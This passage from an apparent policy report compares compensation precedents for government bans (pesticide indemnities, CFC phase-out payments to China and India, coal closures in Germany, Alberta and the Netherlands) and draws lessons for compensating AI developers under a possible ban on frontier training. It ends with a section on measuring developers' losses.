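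The court also objected to the unequal treatment of competitors, since E.ON and EnBW had enough plants to use nearly all of their 2002 allowances while RWE and Vattenfall did not. The size of the loss also played some part, because the judges required a remedy only because substantial amounts of output would go unused.

The more basic objection is that the cases come from different legal systems. German judges can require payment for an unreasonably harsh restriction even when the state has expropriated nothing, whereas American judges have to find a taking. Barnwell's owners might have received something under Germany's constitution because of the 20 years of encouragement, while an American court might have treated RWE's allowance as a privilege that Congress could withdraw. Two cases cannot show how much of the difference in outcome came from the promises and how much from the law.

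Nuclear companies themselves acted as if promises mattered most. After Barnwell, many told GAO that they would not return to reprocessing without a federal guarantee against policy changes. One suggestion was a contract to sell plutonium to the government, which would owe a penalty if its own policy stopped the deliveries.

AI developers might ask for something similar in return for accepting a ban. A government short of money could copy Germany's 2002 bargain and let them sell existing models for five more years, or use a fixed amount of computation for further training. This would cost little at first. But if the danger grew and the government had to withdraw the permission early, the developers would have a much stronger claim to compensation than they have today. The law could reduce that risk by stating from the start that officials may cut the permission short on safety grounds, and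 how much, if anything, the government would then owe.

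## Chemical bans: pesticides, ozone-depleting gases and weapons inspections

Unlike Barnwell's owners, American pesticide makers had a promise of payment if the government changed its mind. From 1972 to 1988, federal law required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to compensate anyone who still owned a pesticide that the agency had banned as an urgent danger. The scheme strained the agency's budget, and Congress withdrew the promise from most of the industry. An international fund had more success in the 1990s and 2000s when it paid China and India to close factories that made ozone-destroying gases.

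### How the pesticide indemnity worked

A company needs EPA registration, in effect a licence, to sell a pesticide in the United States. The agency can cancel a registration, but if the company asks for a hearing, cancellation can take years, and sales continue in the meantime. To stop sales sooner, the agency can suspend the registration if it finds an "imminent hazard". In an emergency, it can do so before a hearing. The pesticide statute, FIFRA, required compensation only when the EPA had both suspended and cancelled a product.

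Ferguson and Gray (1989), in *1988 FIFRA Amendments*, explain that Congress added this duty to protect people holding stock when the EPA had to act quickly. Stocks of farm chemicals can be very large just before a growing season. Ferguson was the chief lawyer of the pesticide makers' trade association, and Gray was a senior lawyer at the EPA.

Farmers, dealers and manufacturers could all claim compensation, but only up to the cost of the pesticide they held, according to EPA's *FIFRA Amendments of 1988* (1988). Nobody could claim for lost future sales or for a factory left idle by the ban. The EPA also had to accept the banned stock on request and dispose of it at public expense.

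A manufacturer lost its claim if it knew facts showing that the product was too dangerous to register and kept making it without promptly telling the EPA. This exception is still in the U.S. Code, in the section titled *Indemnities*. An AI statute could copy it by denying compensation to developers that had not reported alarming test results, which would give companies a financial reason to disclose dangers.

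The compensation formula would be harder to adapt to AI. The cost of producing a drum of weedkiller is separate from the cost of the research behind it, but nearly all the cost of an AI model is development. If a statute covered only the cost of making copies, a developer would get almost nothing. If it counted training as a production cost, the hypothetical company from earlier could recover its $2 billion sunk cost. Neither version would cover its $8 billion in lost earnings.

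### What the government paid

In February 1979 the EPA issued an emergency suspension of the herbicide silvex and of several uses of a related product, 2,4,5-T. Chevron, the main producer of silvex, agreed to stop making it, recall it and give up its registrations in return for the right to claim compensation for its stock. In July 1981 a court ordered the government to pay Chevron $12.9 million. Suspending silvex would cost nearly $19 million in all, according to the trade magazine item *Silvex disposal cost to top $12 million*.

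In 1983 the EPA suspended ethylene dibromide (EDB), a pesticide that had contaminated grain. Ferguson and Gray report that claims for EDB and the two herbicides totalled more than $30 million, when the agency was spending about $60 million a year on its whole pesticide programme. Most of the money eventually came from other government funds.

Dinoseb, a weedkiller that could cause birth defects, was expected to cost more than the other three together. The suspension in October 1986 covered some 300 products, according to a Justice Department brief, and officials expected claims of about $40 million. But by September 1988 the EPA had paid only about $20 million for banned stocks since the 1970s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Passes Bill to Revise Pesticide Law*.

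Disposal cost far more than compensation. Ferguson and Gray give an estimate of over $195 million for disposing of the banned stocks, which included 3 to 5 million gallons of dinoseb. A government that banned an AI model would avoid most of this expense, because deleting its weights costs almost nothing.

Companies that were promised payment did not always receive it promptly. In the early 1980s the EPA had no money set aside for claims and told one company that it would hold the company's claim "in abeyance". Another company had to sue before it could collect.

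The Claims Court's *Cedar Chemical Corp. v. United States* (1989) describes a longer wait. Cedar made dinoseb and at first contested the ban on it. By the end of 1987, dinoseb had been off the market for a year, and Cedar's lawyer expected a full hearing to take at least two more years. Cedar agreed to drop its challenge if the EPA would process its claim quickly and take away its unsold stock.

The EPA kept its agreement, but farmers and food processors in the Pacific Northwest then sued to keep dinoseb in use, which they considered essential for peas, beans and berries. The Attorney General refused to approve payment while that case was pending. The court held that Cedar had bargained only for quick processing and could not collect interest for the delay in payment.

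Compensating the manufacturer therefore removed only one opponent of the dinoseb ban. Farmers had already won exemptions from it, after what *Frightening Tale of Dinoseb Is Rule, Not Exception* (1988), a Los Angeles Times opinion article hostile to the industry, calls a "political firestorm". The statute paid farmers for the dinoseb they had in stock but not for crops they might lose without it. Businesses that relied on a banned AI model could oppose the ban just as strongly, and paying its developer would not compensate them.

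### Whether the duty to pay delayed bans

Some members of Congress thought that spending on banned pesticides hindered safety reviews. A House committee called its 1987 report on the subject *Soaring Subsidies for Banned Pesticides Stymie Safety Reviews*. Representative Mike Synar told a hearing that year that spending on disposal of the pesticide EDB was "irrevocably compromising" the EPA's efforts to identify and suspend other unsafe pesticides.

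The budget figures support Synar's complaint. Claims from two bans had reached half the annual pesticide budget, and the EPA could not know in advance that other funds would cover most of them. The indemnity also gave officials a reason not to act quickly, because the government owed nothing if it cancelled a product without suspending it first.

There is much less evidence that the EPA postponed any particular ban to avoid paying. It had rarely used its emergency power by the late 1980s, but the law also required stronger proof for an emergency suspension than for an ordinary cancellation. GAO (1986) found that the agency's special reviews of suspect pesticides generally took two to six years, and blamed missing data and competing demands on the agency's resources. The EPA first tried to impose controls on EDB in 1977 but met protests from manufacturers, according to an article that the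 Congressional Research Service sent to members of Congress (CRS 1985). The agency also suspended dinoseb despite the cost. The duty to pay probably slowed the EPA's work by draining its funds, but it was one of several causes of delay.

The indemnity also affected manufacturers. The D.C. Circuit observed in *National Coalition Against the Misuse of Pesticides v. EPA* (1989) that a company facing cancellation had "every incentive" to keep producing, since the government would usually have to cover the production cost of any unsold product. The court seems to have overlooked that the indemnity applied only if the EPA also suspended the product, but a company that expected a suspension would have had that incentive.

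That case concerned chlordane, a termite killer. Its only manufacturer, Velsicol, agreed in 1987 to stop making and selling it. In return, the EPA let other companies keep selling and using the chlordane they already had, about two months' supply. Environmental groups objected that the EPA was allowing people to use a chemical it considered dangerous. The agency replied that Velsicol would have put much more on the market during six months of hearings, and the court accepted this argument.

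A government could offer an AI developer a similar bargain, letting it sell a finished model for a few more months if it dropped its lawsuit. This would cost the treasury nothing, but it carries a risk that the chlordane deal did not, because a model, unlike a stock of chlordane, doesn't run out. The developer can serve any number of customers with it, and a customer who has downloaded the weights can keep them after the deadline.

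### Moving the cost to manufacturers

Congress first protected the EPA's budget. In December 1987 it barred the agency from paying indemnities out of its own funds, so claims went to the Judgment Fund, a permanent Treasury account for settling legal claims against the United States. It rewrote the indemnity itself in October 1988:

- **Farmers and other end users** kept an automatic right to compensation, from the Judgment Fund.
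- **Dealers and distributors** would get their money back from whoever had sold them the pesticide, unless the seller had warned them in writing that it gave no refunds. The government would pay only if a seller that owed a refund had become insolvent.
- **Manufacturers** would get nothing unless Congress voted money for that specific payment in advance.

The same law made the industry responsible for most disposal. Ferguson and Gray expected refund promises to become a selling point, which would favour companies with strong finances or safe products. In effect, Congress replaced public insurance with a private guarantee whose cost depended on how dangerous the product was.

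The new rules were tested in August 2024, when the EPA issued an emergency suspension of DCPA, a weedkiller that threatened unborn babies. The EPA cancelled the product that October. The manufacturer, AMVAC, took back unopened stock and refunded its distributors, retailers and end users. The EPA invited claims only from end users who were still out of pocket, and only for the price of the product.

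An AI law could divide losses in the same way. A hospital that had prepaid for a year of a model's services could recover its money from the developer, or from the government if the developer went bankrupt. The government's backing would matter more than it does for pesticides, because a ban might take a young AI company's only product off the market. If legislators wanted to compensate developers too, the money should come from a general Treasury account, so that a regulator would not have to choose between banning a model and paying its own staff.

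### Paying China and India to close factories

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosols and foam for decades before scientists discovered that these gases damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments, rich countries agreed to end nearly all CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. China and India stayed out at first but joined after rich countries agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying.

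The reason for paying was therefore to win consent, supported by an argument from fairness, since rich countries had released most of the CFCs. No court had ordered compensation. The fund made three large agreements with China and India to end production:

| Gases and country | Agreed | Maximum payment | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, China | March 1999 | $150 million | 2010 | Production ended in July 2007, except for medical inhalers |
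| CFCs, India | November 1999 | $82 million | 2010 | Production ended in August 2008 |
| HCFCs, China | April 2013 | $385 million | 2030 | In progress |

The CFC agreements cost between $3,000 and $4,000 for each tonne of annual production. Each agreement lowered the limit on output every year, and the fund released the money in annual instalments. The World Bank supervised the work and sent independent auditors to the factories. The auditors compared reported output with purchases of raw materials, because a plant that bought more carbon tetrachloride than its declared CFC production required was probably making more CFCs than reported. Companies also had to dismantle closed production lines so that they could not restart them.

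Both countries finished early. The payments probably helped, but they were not the only cause, because demand was also falling as buyers switched to other chemicals. India brought its final date forward by 17 months in exchange for about $3 million more.

HCFCs are milder ozone-depleting gases that many companies adopted in place of CFCs. China's 2013 agreement covers idle factories as well as working ones, so that no company can be paid to close one plant and then start up a spare. HCFCs are also a legal raw material for plastics, and the agreement forbids plants that take the money from moving the closed capacity into that trade. The fund had reason to be careful, because some HCFC makers had produced extra waste gas in order to be paid for destroying it under a separate scheme.

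Even these checks did not catch everything. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas no one should still have been producing, had been rising since about 2012. A year later another team traced at least 40% of the increase to eastern China. The most likely source was unregistered factories that supplied foam makers. Auditors had confirmed that the declared plants were closed, but it took atmospheric measurements to detect the undeclared ones. Emissions fell quickly after the scientists published their findings and the Chinese authorities acted.

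An AI agreement could use the same annual instalments and rule about idle capacity, but compliance would be harder to verify. A dismantled chemical plant cannot make CFCs, whereas a data centre that has stopped training models looks much the same from outside as one that has not, and its owner can resume training within hours. A secret training run also releases no gas that a monitoring station on another continent could detect. Inspectors would need access to the chips or to records of their computations. A government that paid in full when a developer promised to stop would have little money left to withhold if the developer later cheated.

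### Allowances and a windfall tax in the United States

Rich countries did not pay their own CFC producers to close. In the United States, the EPA gave each company free allowances based on its share of production in 1986 and reduced the total over time. Companies could trade these, so one that left the business early could sell its remaining allowances to a competitor.

These limits could make the producers richer. Owners of refrigerators and car air conditioners still needed CFCs, and no new competitor could enter the market, so the few existing producers could raise their prices. The EPA estimated that they might gain between $1.8 billion and $7.2 billion in extra profit by 2000. Congress responded with a tax that took effect in 1990. It began at $1.37 a pound for the most common CFCs, more than the gases had recently sold for, and reached $5.35 by 1995. The tax captured part of the extra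 profit for the public and gave buyers another reason to switch to substitutes.

CFC producers also had substitutes to sell. DuPont, the largest producer, earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs and developed replacement chemicals for use in refrigerators and air conditioners. A ban was partly an opportunity for a company with patents on the chemicals customers would have to buy instead.

Frontier developers would be in a worse position than the makers of banned refrigerants. A refrigerator owner wants cold food and doesn't care which gas provides it, but a customer would pay for a more advanced model because of its greater capability. Developers could still sell permitted models and specialised tools, but these sales would make up only part of the loss.

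Developers might also collect scarcity profits, depending on the type of ban. A cap on training would probably not create any at first, since it would free chips to serve customers. A freeze on building data centres could create them for the owners of existing sites, and it would make little sense to compensate those owners for the freeze without first counting this gain. A tax on the gain could help pay builders who had to abandon half-finished sites.

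### Liability for weapons inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors visit civilian factories, because many weapons ingredients also have ordinary industrial uses. American companies worried that an inspector might pass their secrets to a foreign competitor. They would have had trouble suing the inspector, because inspectors have legal immunity for their official work.

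Under the 1998 law that put the Chemical Weapons Convention into effect in the United States, a company that loses property or trade secrets through an inspection can sue the United States instead of the inspector. If it claims a taking, it sues in the Court of Federal Claims, but it must first give the government a year's notice, during which officials try to settle the claim through diplomacy. If it claims a wrong such as negligence or theft, it sues in a federal district court. The government can then try to recover the money from those responsible, and the law provides for sanctions against foreign companies that knowingly help to obtain the secrets.

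Inspectors have visited commercial plants in the United States since 2000, but no court appears to have awarded compensation under this provision. One reason may be that inspectors learn few valuable secrets. Companies can cover equipment and restrict access to sensitive areas, and when the Senate approved the convention, it insisted that no samples leave the country for analysis. A company might also never discover a leak, or be unable to prove that an inspector caused it. The absence of awards shows that the promise has cost the government little, but it is weaker evidence that no secrets have leaked.

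The same promise could be much more expensive for AI. Stolen model weights are a finished product that can run on rented chips, whereas a stolen chemical recipe still requires a factory. MIRI's draft treaty would let inspectors request copies of some models, so a single leak could expose the government to a claim for most of a model's value. Much less public money would be at risk if inspectors examined models on the developer's own machines and took away only their conclusions.

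## Coal phase-outs and the treatment of stranded assets

A coal plant can run for 40 years or more, so closing it early can strand much of the money invested in it. Germany agreed to pay the energy company RWE €2.6 billion for closing its lignite plants early. When the Netherlands banned coal power and RWE claimed €1.4 billion, a Dutch court awarded it nothing. Both governments wanted to cut carbon emissions, and neither had found new faults in RWE's plants.

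| Closure | Sum | Formula | Legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German lignite | €2.6 billion to RWE, up to €1.75 billion to LEAG | Negotiated totals, later defended as lost profit and extra costs | 2020 statute and a contract; EU approval | RWE leaves the market by 2030, LEAG by 2038 |
| German hard coal | Less than €1 billion for over 10 gigawatts | Each winner's own bid, under a falling cap | Same statute | Early rounds drew many bids, later ones too few |
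| Alberta | C$1.36 billion over 14 years | Book value of the plants | Contracts; probably no duty to pay | Coal power ended in 2024 |
| Netherlands | No general payment | Five or ten years' notice for most plants | 2019 statute | Courts upheld the ban |

### Germany's settlement with the lignite companies

Lignite is a soft brown coal that costs too much to transport, so companies burn it next to the mine. In 2020 the German parliament passed a law to end all coal power by 2038 and promised payments to RWE and LEAG, the main lignite operator in the east. The government had considered closing the plants without compensation but thought this would interfere more severely with the owners' property, according to *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418*. The companies then signed a contract giving up the right to sue.

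EU countries need the Commission's approval before they subsidise a company. In March 2021 the Commission opened an investigation into Germany's planned compensation. It doubted Germany's estimate of the profits the companies would lose, which assumed that the plants could have run for another 48 to 70 years and used price forecasts from 2018. Power companies in the EU must hold an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the price of allowances had risen since those forecasts.

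Germany submitted a new calculation in December 2022. It covered only nine of RWE's 16 installations and counted lost profits only until the end of 2026. It used market prices for future delivery of electricity and emission allowances instead of long-range forecasts. It put the present value of the lost profits at €2.2 billion. The compensation, to be paid in instalments until 2029, had a present value of €1.7 billion. The Commission approved the payment in December 2023. By then RWE had shut five power units and a briquette factory, according to its *European Commission approves compensation for early phase-out of coal* (2023), although it had not yet received any of the money.

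The new calculation is weak evidence that the original sum was right. For four of the installations, it used prices from October and November 2022, when the loss of Russian gas had made electricity extremely expensive. The government had settled on €2.6 billion two years earlier, so it was using the calculation to justify a figure it had already agreed.

### Whether Germany overpaid

Eight local energy companies complained to the Commission that 13 of RWE's 16 installations had opened before 1976 and that RWE must have recovered its investment in them long ago. They cited a 2018 paper by the German parliament's research service, which concluded that the state could in principle close such plants without compensation. Germany's own figures support the complaint. Fourteen of the 16 installations would have had no book value left by their closing dates, and the two newest would have had about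 €570 million between them in 2030, little more than a fifth of the compensation RWE will receive.

The plants may also have been losing money when the government made its offer. In 2020 electricity sold for an average of €30.50 per megawatt-hour, and an allowance to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide cost €25. A lignite plant emits roughly a tonne per megawatt-hour, so after buying allowances it had about €5 left to pay for mining, wages and repairs. That was not enough, though a company that had bought its allowances earlier would have paid less for them.

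RWE replied that the payment was smaller than its loss, because its operating licences had no end date and closing the plants also made its mines worthless. It added that the government had bought legal certainty, because without a settlement it might have faced years of litigation. Later prices also support RWE's case. In 2022 electricity averaged €235 and an allowance €81, so a plant that looked worthless in 2020 could have been very profitable.

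The critics seem right about what the plants were worth when the government made its offer. RWE has a better argument about the mines, which it must restore earlier than planned. Germany's later arrangement with LEAG handles uncertainty about future earnings more sensibly. About €1.2 billion of it is for social costs and restoring mines, according to World Energy. The remaining €550 million or so is for lost earnings and can change with market conditions, carbon prices and the final closing date. A government could likewise adjust compensation for an AI developer's lost profits as conditions change, since nobody can forecast those profits reliably either.

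### How the hard-coal auctions worked

Germany used auctions for hard coal plants. These plants do not depend on a nearby mine, because hard coal can be shipped from as far away as Australia, and they had many owners. An auction would not have worked well for lignite, because RWE and LEAG controlled 90% of the capacity.

In each round, the government announced how much capacity it wanted to close and the most it would pay per megawatt. Each owner then stated the payment it would accept. Officials divided that figure by the plant's usual annual emissions per megawatt and accepted the bids with the lowest cost per tonne until they had enough capacity. Winners received what they had asked for and had to stop burning coal.

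In an example with invented numbers, the government wants to close 1,000 megawatts and will pay up to €150,000 per megawatt.

| Plant | Capacity (MW) | Bid per MW | Annual emissions per MW (tonnes) | Bid per tonne | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | €40,000 | 4,000 | €10 | €16 million |
| B | 300 | €60,000 | 5,000 | €12 | €18 million |
| C | 300 | €50,000 | 2,500 | €20 | €15 million |
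| D | 500 | €120,000 | 4,000 | €30 | None |

The government closes plants A, B and C for €49 million. Plant B ranks ahead of C, even though B's owner asked for more money, because closing B prevents more emissions. Plant D keeps running, and its owner can bid again next year. By then the cap will have fallen to €100,000, so the owner can no longer ask for €120,000. If the owner waits until the auctions end, the government will close the plant without compensation.

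Germany's auctions for closing hard-coal plants capped compensation at €165,000 per megawatt in the first round and €89,000 in the last. The auctions covered closures from 2020 to 2026, and from 2027 the law provides for closures without compensation. Officials could also order uncompensated closures from 2024 if a round attracted too few bids.

Competition kept prices low in the first round, where eleven plants with about 4,800 megawatts won an average of €66,000 per megawatt, well under half the cap. One was Vattenfall's Moorburg plant in Hamburg, which had opened only in 2015. Later rounds, including the third, attracted too few bids, even though owners faced the threat of closure without compensation. Some owners in the third round received that round's full cap of €155,000 per megawatt. RWE's lignite settlement works out at about €295,000 per megawatt, though it also covers mines.

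AI resembles lignite more than hard coal because it has only a few frontier developers, and each could guess what the others would bid. AI also differs from coal in that every coal plant closure reduces emissions, but if four developers sold their right to train more capable models, a fifth that refused could still build the system the government feared. An auction would be more useful for buying surplus chips, which have many more owners.

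### Alberta's payments for book value

In 2015 the Canadian province of Alberta announced that it would end emissions from coal power by 2030. Twelve of its 18 coal units were due to close or convert to gas by then anyway. For the other six, the province agreed to pay Capital Power, TransAlta and ATCO C$97 million a year from 2017 to 2030, according to *Alberta inks $1.36bn deal with three firms to shut down coal plants*. The money came from the province's carbon charge on large industrial emitters.

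Under the formula, the province paid each owner the plant's net book value (the part of its cost not yet written off) multiplied by the share of the plant's remaining life that fell after 2030. For example, if a plant had a net book value of C$600 million and 30 years left but had to close after 15, the owner would receive half, or C$300 million. Under TransAlta's contract, published as *Exhibit 99.2*, the province could check the book value. It also had to pay TransAlta the difference if another company received a materially better formula, which gave each company less reason to delay signing.

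Alberta probably had no legal duty to pay. Nigel Bankes, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told The Narwhal that this was "crystal clear", because nobody is entitled to unchanged environmental rules without a specific commitment. *The End of Coal*, from the Canadian research institute IISD, explains that Alberta paid to reassure investors and to help the phase-out survive a change of government.

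Investors seem to have expected less compensation. TransAlta's shares rose 17% the day after the announcement, and Capital Power's rose almost 10% (Lewis 2016, *Alberta makes $1.36-billion deal with power producers to shutter coal units*). But the province had also settled a dispute with Capital Power over cancelled power contracts, so the payments do not explain the whole rise.

Alberta's last coal unit switched to gas in 2024, more than six years before the deadline and under a different governing party. Cheap gas and the carbon charge had made coal unattractive, so the province was partly paying for closures that would have happened anyway.

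In 2020 Alberta scrapped rules that had protected land from coal mining since 1976. After protests, it reversed that decision the next year and cancelled leases. Five companies sued for a combined C$16 billion, and the province settled one of the cases for more than C$140 million (BNN Bloomberg, *Alberta pays out $143 million to company over coal policy reversal*, 2025).

Alberta's 2016 agreements also left out the mines that supplied the power plants. Westmoreland, an American company that owned some of the mines, claimed $470 million from Canada under NAFTA, according to Law360's *Canada Escapes Claim Over Plan To Phase Out Coal*. Westmoreland argued that Alberta had discriminated against it by paying only Canadian companies. Canada replied that the plan concerned emissions from generating electricity.

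A tribunal dismissed the claim in January 2022 because the mines had changed hands in a bankruptcy, according to Climate Case Chart's *Westmoreland v. Canada*. The original company filed its own claim that year and lost in December 2024. The second tribunal held that it had sued too late and no longer had a qualifying investment, according to the Government of Canada's *NAFTA* page on the case. Neither tribunal decided whether the payments were discriminatory. A government that compensated its own AI developers but not a foreign owner of data centres could face the same discrimination argument if the owner sued in time and held a qualifying investment.

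### The Dutch ban and what owners should have foreseen

The Dutch law of December 2019 bans power plants from burning coal but lets them use other fuels. Older plants had five years to comply and newer ones ten. Vattenfall's Hemweg plant in Amsterdam had to stop almost immediately, and the government paid the company €52.5 million. Other owners could ask for help only if the ban hit them disproportionately hard compared with their competitors.

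The German companies RWE and Uniper sued the Dutch government for €1.4 billion and €1 billion respectively, according to *Dutch court dismisses damage claims by RWE and Uniper* by SOMO, a Dutch group that campaigns against corporate abuses. The companies said the government had invited them to build the plants. The government replied that the plants were already losing money and that the companies wanted compensation for bad investments (BNN Bloomberg, 2022). In November 2022 the district court in The Hague rejected the claims. IISD's *Dutch court denies compensation to RWE and Uniper* reports that the court found the ban proportionate and held that the owners could have foreseen that a ban would follow if they did not cut their emissions very sharply before 2020.

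Uniper appealed and lost. It had spent about €1.6 billion on a plant near Rotterdam that began generating in 2014. To decide what Uniper should have foreseen, the appeal court in The Hague asked what a careful company would have known in April 2009, when Uniper made its final decision to build (Gerechtshof Den Haag, 2025).

Ministers had said repeatedly that new coal plants were welcome only if they fitted future climate policy. A 2005 government report warned that a plant built then would last until about 2050, by which time it would no longer be allowed to emit carbon dioxide. In 2007 a minister told investors to plan for equipment to capture the gas and store it underground. Uniper's predecessor wrote in 2008 that it expected full-scale capture to be feasible at the new plant by 2020, but Uniper never installed it. The court reasoned that the company should have realised the government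 might stop the emissions another way if capture failed.

Uniper could point to a minister's written statement from 2003 that anyone thinking of building a coal plant must be certain that it could still run 15 years later. The court accepted that officials might have encouraged the company, but held that they had always attached the climate condition. No law mentioned a coal ban in 2009, but the court held that clear official statements were enough warning. It assumed for the sake of argument that the plant would have to close, and still treated the loss as an ordinary business risk. It gave the ten years' notice some weight, but much less than the warnings.

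Both companies had also begun arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty, which Vattenfall had used against Germany. Germany's highest civil court ruled in July 2023 that EU law bars such cases within the EU. RWE withdrew its claim that October, according to a minister's letter to the Dutch parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister voor Klimaat en Energie*, 2023). Uniper had already withdrawn because the German government had made withdrawal a condition of rescuing it during the energy crisis. No tribunal ruled on the ban, but the two cases cost the Netherlands €5.4 million, SOMO reports.

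The appeal judgment would help a European government that banned dangerous AI capabilities, because developers have publicly warned about those dangers, much as Uniper's predecessor wrote about capturing carbon. But the court relied mainly on what the state had told investors. A government that has courted AI companies for years without mentioning limits would have a weaker defence, at least for investments made before it began to warn them.

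### How common compensation is

Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out*, compiled a database of national promises to end coal power and the public money attached to them. They found that 43 countries had promised an end date and that 23 of those also planned compensation. South Africa planned compensation without setting a date. The planned compensation totaled $209 billion, with a range of $163 billion to $258 billion.

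Every country with a large coal fleet and an ambitious phase-out plan offered compensation, while those that offered none had small fleets and little or no mining. On average, governments planned to spend $37.50 for each tonne of carbon dioxide that early closure would avoid, within the range of recent EU carbon prices. The amount of avoided emissions predicted compensation better than any other factor tested, including national wealth and the size of the coal industry.

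The figures are a poor guide to what governments usually pay plant owners. About half of the total is for Indonesia, Vietnam and South Africa, and most of that half is an extrapolation. Rich countries had committed only $25 billion of the $107 billion, and the United States withdrew from all three agreements in 2025. In the other countries, 65% of the money was for regional development, 23% for coal companies and 6% for workers, and only six countries paid companies.

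Nacke and colleagues also estimated the cost of extending compensation to China and India, which have the two largest coal fleets. Closing their plants fast enough to limit global warming to 1.5°C would avoid about 86 billion tonnes of emissions. At $37.50 a tonne, compensation would cost $3.2 trillion, about 15 times the existing total. A slower schedule that limited warming to 2°C would cost $2.4 trillion. The estimates are rough because they apply an average from much smaller programmes to two countries that have not agreed to end coal power.

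The study shows that compensation is normal when a country gives up a large coal industry. It does not establish its title's claim that compensation is necessary, because a large industry may just be better at demanding money. No country in the study planned to spend more than 0.1% of its national income a year from its own budget. In the United States that would be about $30 billion a year, much less than investors could lose if a ban hit every frontier developer.

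### Why utilities had a stronger claim

American electric utilities have recovered stranded costs even when no law closed their plants. Until the 1990s, most were local monopolies. State regulators set their prices and required them to serve every customer, and in return let them charge enough to recover sensible investments and earn a reasonable profit. Many states then let customers choose cheaper suppliers, which left some utilities with plants that could not earn back their cost. If a utility had yet to recover $1 billion of a plant's cost, and the plant was worth $400 million in a competitive market, its stranded cost was $600 million.

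Estimates of utilities' stranded costs across the United States often exceeded $100 billion. California, Pennsylvania and other states let utilities recover much of their share through a charge on electricity bills, which customers had to pay even if they changed supplier. The estimates were often unreliable, and some utilities later sold plants for more than their book value.

The economists Gregory Sidak and Daniel Spulber argued that regulation had been a contract and that states would break it by ending the utilities' monopolies without compensating them. Opponents replied that nobody had promised the utilities a permanent monopoly. The Supreme Court had given the companies only limited support. In Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch (1989), it let Pennsylvania stop utilities from charging customers for cancelled nuclear plants because the companies' overall return was still reasonable. Most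 of what the utilities recovered came through state legislatures and regulators.

A venture-funded AI company cannot make even the utilities' argument. No regulator has limited its profits or forced it to serve unprofitable customers, and its investors could have kept everything they earned if the business had succeeded. It also has no captive customers who could pay a special charge.

But a utility that builds power lines or a power station for an AI data centre may have a traditional stranded-asset claim. If a ban left the data centre idle, the utility would ask regulators to let it recover the cost from its other customers, including households. Ohio reduced the risk to those customers in 2025 by requiring new data centres served by AEP Ohio, a large utility, to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. A ban would not automatically cancel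 that obligation.

### Giving AI companies time instead of money

Advance notice of a ban is worth more to the owner of an AI chip than to the owner of a coal plant, because chips lose their value much faster. Large cloud companies usually write off their servers over five or six years, and some investors think the newest chips lose most of their value in two or three. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips that lose value evenly over five years. With three years' notice, it would have $4 billion left to recover when the ban began, and with five years' notice it would have none. The owner of a new coal plant that lost value evenly over 40 years would still have three-quarters of its cost left to recover after ten years' notice.

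A few years' notice could replace most of the compensation for hardware, at no cost to the treasury. Buildings and power connections last longer than chips, but other businesses can often use them.

However, notice could defeat the purpose of a capability ban. A coal plant does gradual and fairly predictable harm while its owner winds it down, but an AI developer could use three years of notice to train the models that the law was meant to prevent, and the approaching deadline would give it a reason to hurry. The resulting weights could outlast the chips and the notice period. The Dutch parliament gave the newest coal plants as much notice as its climate obligations allowed, but a similar safety limit for a dangerous AI capability might allow no notice.

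The government could avoid this by banning the dangerous training immediately and letting owners use their chips for everything else. Dutch law similarly bans power plants from burning coal but not from operating. Developers would still lose what they had spent on unfinished training runs above the limit, and more time would not help them recover it because they would not be allowed to finish those runs.

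## Setting the price, and what patent buyouts can teach

Alberta paid coal companies for the unrecovered cost of their plants, while Germany defended its payment to RWE as compensation for lost profit. A government that compensated AI developers would have to choose between these two measures. For a young company whose value lies mostly in future profit, a payment for lost profit could be several times larger than one for unrecovered cost.

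### Measuring the loss

Unrecovered cost is the sunk cost described earlier. The fall in market value is what investors would pay for the company before the ban, minus what they would pay after it. Lost profit is what the company would have earned without the ban, minus what it can still earn. Any calculation also has to account for the value of the lawful assets the company keeps, such as permitted models and chips that can serve customers.

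In an example with invented figures, a company would be worth $1,000 million if no ban came and $400 million if one did. Investors think there is a 20% chance of a ban, so they value the company at 80% of $1,000 million plus 20% of $400 million, or $880 million. The company has spent $150 million on the models a ban would forbid, and it cannot recover that money.

| Measure | Calculation | Payment |
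|---|---|---|
| Unrecovered cost | Money spent on forbidden models, minus resale and reuse | $150 million |
| Fall in market value | $880 million − $400 million | $480 million |
| Loss compared with a world without a ban | $1,000 million − $400 million | $600 million |
| Full market value, ignoring what remains lawful | $880 million | $880 million |

Paying the full market value is plainly wrong unless the government takes over the company, because otherwise the owners would also keep a business worth $400 million. The choice between $480 million and $600 million is harder. Investors had already cut the company's value by $120 million because of the risk of a ban. Someone who bought it for $880 million and then received $600 million would profit from the ban, holding $1,000 million in cash and shares. With a payment of $480 million, that buyer would break even.

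The $480 million measure depends heavily on which day's price the government starts from. If a bill advances until investors put the chance of a ban at 90%, the company's price falls to $460 million. A government that measured the loss from the price on the day before the vote would pay only $60 million. When courts value land for a new road, they usually ignore price changes that the road plan caused, and an AI statute could use prices from before the bill was introduced. But people have discussed AI bans for years, so any recent price already reflects some risk of one.

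A promise to pay would also raise the company's market price. If the law guaranteed investors compensation for the full fall in market value, they would no longer discount the company for the risk of a ban. They would bid its value up to $1,000 million, and the government would owe $600 million after all.

Lost profit should in principle equal the fall in market value, since investors pay for the profits they expect. In practice, experts can disagree more about lost profit. For example, a company that would earn $100 million a year forever is worth $1,000 million if future income is discounted at 10% a year, but only $667 million at 15%. Adding unrecovered cost to lost profit would count the same money twice, because the company would have used its earnings to recover its costs.

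Each reason for paying supports a different measure of compensation. If a court found a taking, it would normally award the market value of the property taken, which might be one data centre rather than the whole company. Fairness better supports paying unrecovered costs, which returns what the company put in without paying for profits it only hoped to make. However, this does little for people who bought shares later at a high price. If the goal is to win the company's consent, the minimum is about $480 million, because agreeing to a ban that is certain to take effect would reduce its value from $880 million to $400 million.

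### The scale in late 2026

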